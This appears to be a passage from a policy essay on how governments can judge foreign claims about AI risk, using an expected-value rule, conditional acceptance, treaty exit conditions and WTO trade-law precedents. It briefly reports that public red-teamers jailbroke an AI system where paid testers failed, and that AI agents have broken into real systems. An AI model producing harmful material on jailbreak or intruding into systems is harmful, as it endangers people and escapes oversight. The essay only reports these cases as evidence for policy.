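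Developing countries have made similar arguments about AI. In Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries at the UN, rejected technological monopolies that hold back their development. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. In 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN that called for help in building poorer countries' AI capacity. The United States was also a sponsor, so supporting the resolution did not mean siding with China against Washington.

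American policy has given these governments a concrete reason for suspicion. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that let 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Biden officials worried partly that chips would leak to China through third countries, which was a plausible concern. But Kenyan officials could see that Washington had been ready to limit their country's access to chips without accusing it of any wrongdoing.

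Other governments complain that talk of catastrophe crowds out more immediate concerns. Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India made this complaint mildly in Paris in February 2025. He acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but said that humans still hold the key to their future, and he devoted much more of his speech to jobs, skills and access. Two months later, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, with computing power among its main purposes.

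India hosted the next global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It called the event an "impact" summit, whereas Britain had called the first one a "safety" summit. The new name reflected the hosts' priorities and also suited an American administration that disliked safety rules. Amodei spoke at the summit, and more than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

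Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about the immediate harms. This weakens the complaint that existential warnings distract the public from immediate harms. The experiments did not test whether the warnings divert officials' time, as might happen if the only two people in a small ministry who understand AI spent a month preparing for a summit on superintelligence.

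Public concern about AI does not divide neatly between North and South. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, as were about half in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. In South Korea, only 16 percent were. Pew did not ask about catastrophe, however, and a person who worries about losing a job to AI may think an AI takeover absurd.

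Some people in the Global South take the larger warnings seriously and are working on the risks. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and India announced its own institute in January 2025. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to study extreme risks from AI. Such countries have practical reasons to care, because if attackers or runaway agents exploit a flaw in widely used software, a hospital in Nairobi may be as exposed as one in New York and have far fewer engineers to repair it.

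## Deciding what to accept while doubt remains

A ministry that puts the chance of a real threat at 39 percent still has to vote yes or no. To decide, it also needs to know how bad the threat would be, what the restriction would cost, and how much difference its own country's restraint would make. One rule combines all four:

**Accept the restriction if p × r × L is greater than C**

Here *p* is the chance, from the Bayesian calculation, that the threat is real. *L* is the loss the country would suffer if the threat came true, and *r* is the share of that loss that the country's own restraint would prevent. *C* is the cost of that restraint to the country.

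Suppose L is $1,000 billion and C is $5 billion. If r is 0.1, restraint would save $100 billion if the threat is real, so the ministry should accept whenever p is above 5 percent. If r is 0.01, restraint would save only $10 billion, so p has to be above 50 percent. The table applies both values of r to the accusation of secret enrichment from the earlier calculation.

| What the ministry has learned | p | Expected saving if r = 0.1 | Expected saving if r = 0.01 |
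|---|---|---|---|
| An accusation, then an empty search | 17% | 17 | 1.7 |
| The accusation alone | 39% | 39 | 3.9 |
| The accusation is certainly sincere | 63% | 63 | 6.3 |

When r is 0.1, every figure is well above the cost of 5, so the ministry should accept in all three cases and officials don't need to argue about the claimant's honesty. When r is 0.01, the ministry should refuse in the first two cases and accept in the third, so the decision depends on how much it trusts the claimant.

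Claimants usually talk about p and L, but r varies more between countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a Dutch export ban can slow another country's AI development considerably. A country that neither makes chips nor trains frontier models can do very little by itself.

A government that refuses to act alone may still have good reason to join others. Suppose ten similar countries each have an r of 0.01 and their efforts add up. Each would need a probability above 50 percent to act alone. If all ten restrain themselves together, each still gives up 5 but avoids a tenth of the loss, so the threshold falls to 5 percent. A government can therefore refuse to act alone and, without contradicting itself, offer to accept the same restriction once the others have signed. But if the restriction works only when every major producer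 joins, one holdout can bring r close to zero for everyone.

### When the claimed loss is enormous

A claimant can easily abuse the rule by predicting a larger loss, L. If L is 10 million instead of 1,000, the threshold at an r of 0.01 falls to one chance in 20,000, and almost any claim passes. The "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney worked in much the same way.

Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistake. People sensibly insure their houses against fires that have far less than a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, and insurers can estimate that chance from records of past fires. An official who says "one in a thousand" only because nobody can rule a disaster out is guessing, and multiplying that number by 10 million makes the guess look important without making it more reliable.

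A ministry that counts unlikely disasters when it estimates the harm from a threat should also count them when it estimates the harm from acting against that threat. Restricting AI could delay medical discoveries or leave one country with a dangerous amount of power. Before invading Iraq, the US government neglected the harm that the invasion itself could cause.

The ministry should also ask exactly how its restraint would prevent the disaster. If L is 10 million and p is 10 percent, the expected saving is 100 when r is one in ten thousand, but only 1 when r is one in a million. Nobody can measure such small shares, so the answer has to be a plausible chain of events, such as a particular laboratory being unable to buy a particular machine.

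These cautions do not justify dismissing AI warnings from people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 50 percent, because those probabilities are not tiny. If the evidence supports them, an enormous loss is a good reason to act. One practical compromise is to apply the rule twice, first with the claimant's L and then with the largest loss for which someone has shown a detailed mechanism. If the restriction passes only with the claimant's figure, the ministry might take only steps that are cheap and easy to reverse.

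### Accepting for now

Full acceptance gives the most protection if the threat is real, but leaves the government little to bargain with when it later asks for evidence. Refusal preserves trade and research, but may help the threat grow. Under conditional acceptance, the government starts to comply but continues only if the claimant meets certain terms.

To compare the three, suppose r is 0.01, p is 39 percent, and the restriction lasts five years, with costs and benefits spread evenly. Full acceptance saves 3.9 on average and costs 5, a net loss of 1.1. Refusal gains and loses nothing. Now suppose the claimant will arrange the inspectors' search from the earlier example, but only if the ministry accepts the restriction for the first year. That year brings a net loss of about 0.2. The inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding something, which would raise p to 90 percent and give the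 other four years a net gain of 3.2. If they find nothing, the ministry ends the restriction. Accepting the restriction on these terms gains the ministry about 0.75 on average.

If the ministry could get the same search without accepting anything, it would do slightly better to wait. Conditional acceptance makes sense when the government's agreement brings it evidence it could not otherwise get, or when waiting is dangerous.

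| Condition | What it guards against | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant shows its evidence and dissents | Overstatement and hidden disagreement | Time, and secrets the government must keep from its own public | The claimant chooses the files, or shows them only to a minister who cannot judge them |
| The claimant accepts the same limits | A restriction meant to preserve an advantage | The claimant may withdraw a useful proposal | The same limit hurts one side much more |
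| An expiry date | A restriction that outlasts its reasons | Companies prepare to race when it ends | Renewal becomes routine, or the limit ends just as the danger peaks |
| Agreed findings that end the restriction | A claimant that keeps changing its demands | Long negotiations over tests | The test is easy to pass but misses the danger |
| Compensation | One country paying for everyone's safety | Money, and dependence on the payer | Payments stop, but the lost industry does not return |

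Compensation lowers the threshold for acceptance. If the claimant pays 3 of the 5, the threshold at an r of 0.01 falls from 50 to 20 percent, and the ministry can accept at 39 percent. A claimant's willingness to pay is also some evidence that it believes its warning. However, a well-compensated government may stop caring whether the warning is true.

The hardest condition to write is a list of agreed findings that would end a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how governments might end a treaty that capped the computing power used to train AI. The earlier treaties it surveyed, on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, offered little help because none listed findings that would end them. They mainly had expiry dates and rules for withdrawal.

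Finke's difficulty is that tests that capture the danger well are usually hard to verify. Governments could count AI accidents and relax the cap after a quiet period, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Accidents with permitted models are also weak evidence of how dangerous much stronger models would be.

Even a demanding test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too early.

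Finke would therefore let a new organisation propose the findings during the treaty's first five years. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke expects the first members to press other countries to join, so a small country should ask for a say in those findings before it signs.

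### How trade law handles disputed health risks

Governments already have rules for a similar problem in food trade. When a country bans foreign beef as unsafe, exporters cannot easily tell whether it is protecting its consumers or its farmers. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health since 1995. It does not cover weapons or AI, but a ministry could borrow its terms.

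*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the main rulings. Each country may choose how much protection it wants, but Article 5.1 requires it to base its measures on a risk assessment. If another member asks, the country must disclose what it considered and how much risk it decided to accept.

Article 5.7 covers cases in which "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient" for such an assessment. A country may then act provisionally, on four conditions:

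1. The evidence really is too weak for an adequate risk assessment.
2. The measure rests on the relevant information that is available.
3. The country tries to get the information it lacks.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

**Beef hormones.** In the 1980s the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States challenged this, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled against the ban. Europe's studies showed a general risk of cancer from hormones, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.

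Europe kept the ban, and the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs worth $116.8 million. Europe also commissioned 17 new studies. In 2003 it made the ban permanent for one hormone, which its scientists considered a proven cause of cancer, and provisional for the other five. A WTO panel rejected both parts in 2008. The Appellate Body then overturned the panel's reasoning but, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed site on environmental law, did not rule on whether either part was legal. The two sides settled in 2009. Europe kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, and the United States began to lift its tariffs. The settlement was close to compensation, and after two decades the two sides still had not agreed on the risk.

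The hormones case also tested whether equal limits are a sign of good faith. The first panel suspected protectionism, partly because European farmers had used the hormones less than American ones before the ban. The Appellate Body disagreed, noting that Europe had also banned its own farmers from using them. Applying the ban at home is good evidence of sincerity, but the panel's suspicion was reasonable because the ban cost European farmers less. A worldwide freeze on larger AI models would similarly bind American companies while leaving them in the lead.

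In 2008 the Appellate Body also said that outsiders reviewing a risk assessment should check that it has "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" behind it and that the results justify the measure, rather than decide whether it is correct. The evidence can come from a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. A ministry without an AI laboratory could apply this standard, though an assessment by respected experts who made an honest mistake would often pass.

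Japan restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. The rules included three orchard inspections a year and a 500-metre buffer zone. The United States objected that ripe, healthy-looking apples did not spread the disease. Japan replied that its rules were at least justified as provisional measures, because scientists had not resolved every uncertainty.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected that argument in 2003. Scientists had 200 years of studies and experience, and good evidence that the risk was negligible. The judges held that Article 5.7 applies when the evidence is insufficient, not merely because some uncertainty remains. They also faulted Japan for assessing all the plants that might carry fire blight together instead of examining apples specifically. According to *Japan – Apples*, a WTO case summary, Japan then cut the number of inspections to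 one and the buffer zone to ten metres, but a panel in 2005 still found nearly all the revised rules unsupported.

By these standards, a general warning that AI is dangerous would not justify a limit on a particular chip or model. The claimant would have to connect that product to the harm. A provisional limit aimed at loss of control might meet the standards, because AI agents have already broken into real systems and nobody can reliably estimate what much stronger ones would do. The claimant would also have to say what evidence is missing and how it plans to get it.

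Article 5.7 is weakest when the evidence never arrives. The Appellate Body treats insufficient evidence as temporary, but research may not settle the risk of losing control of AI for many years. Lang (2008) pointed out that it was not entirely clear what would happen if a government kept a provisional measure without doing the required research and review. A ministry that borrows Article 5.7 should therefore add an expiry date to its provisional measures.

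### When the claimant invokes national security

Trade law requires much less of a government that says it is protecting its security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other international emergency. But the government does not have to publish a risk assessment, look for better evidence or review the measure later.

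Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, traces the argument over this exception to 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and objected that almost anything could count as part of a country's "war potential". Chips raise the same problem, because the same chip can train a medical model or a military one.

A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. Russia argued that only Russia could judge its security needs. The panel decided that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed and whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect Russia's security. Russia passed this easy test. Saudi Arabia partly failed it in 2020, when a panel found no plausible link between the country's security and its refusal to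 prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network. In 2022 the United States lost cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rules for Hong Kong goods, because panels found no emergency that would justify them.

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, two months after the United States introduced them. It argued that they were meant to preserve America's technological lead, and said the US control list covered 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements. The United States replied that national security was a political matter that the WTO could not review. The dispute had not reached a panel by the time Jaffe's article appeared in April 2026. Jaffe considers the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call".

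A victory might do China little good. The United States has blocked every appointment to the Appellate Body for years, and *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports the 97th such block in May. The body has no members left, so a losing government can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing. *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (South Centre, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February, after losing a case China brought over American tax credits.

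The United States wants to weaken outside review further. Its March proposal, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), would let each member decide for itself whether the security exception applies, and panels could only note that a government had invoked it. It argues that litigation is futile because no government will drop a measure it considers essential to its security. That is probably true, and Europe did not drop its hormone ban either. But the hormone rulings pushed Europe to commission 17 studies, which gave everyone more evidence about the risk. Under the American proposal, a government that invoked security would have no such reason to produce evidence.

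*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the Biden administration's December 2024 suggestion that a country hurt by a security measure could seek "rebalancing" without challenging the security judgment. The Trump administration's March proposal does not mention this. A small country could still ask for rebalancing in direct talks, since arguing about money would not require it to reveal any secrets.

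### Whether conditions cause fatal delay

A government that insists on evidence may still be waiting for it when the disaster happens, which is a fair objection to requiring that every condition be met before it acts. But a government can include an expiry date, agreed findings and compensation in the same document that starts the restriction, and comply while it waits for the evidence. Article 5.7 works this way, and in an emergency the WTO takes the urgency into account when it judges a government's efforts to gather more information.

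Delay also tends to do the least harm where trust matters most. If the danger is spread evenly over five years, a month's delay loses a sixtieth of the benefit. In the running example, that loss is 0.65 when r is 0.1 and 0.065 when r is 0.01. A country with the larger r should accept at once anyway, because its threshold is only 5 percent. A country with the smaller r can usually take a month to examine the evidence, unless many such countries are waiting for one another, in which case their small delays add up.

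If the whole danger falls within the next month, waiting a month removes any chance of preventing it. Anyone who claims this needs evidence for the timing as well as the threat, and intelligence agencies have been least accurate about timing.

Accepting a risk claim provisionally works only if the government can later undo the measures it takes in response. It can lift an export ban in a day but cannot quickly reassemble a research team that has moved abroad, so it should require more evidence before closing a laboratory than before pausing a sale. Refusing a request can also have irreversible effects. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them, so it may be worth agreeing to postpone publication for three months even if the evidence is weak.

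The agreement should also specify what happens if the claimant misses a deadline. Under the snapback procedure in the 2015 Iran deal, inaction restored the sanctions. A receiving state could write the opposite rule, under which the restriction lapses after six months unless the claimant has shown its evidence to an agreed examiner. This would give the claimant a reason to hurry, while the receiving state would still comply from the first day.
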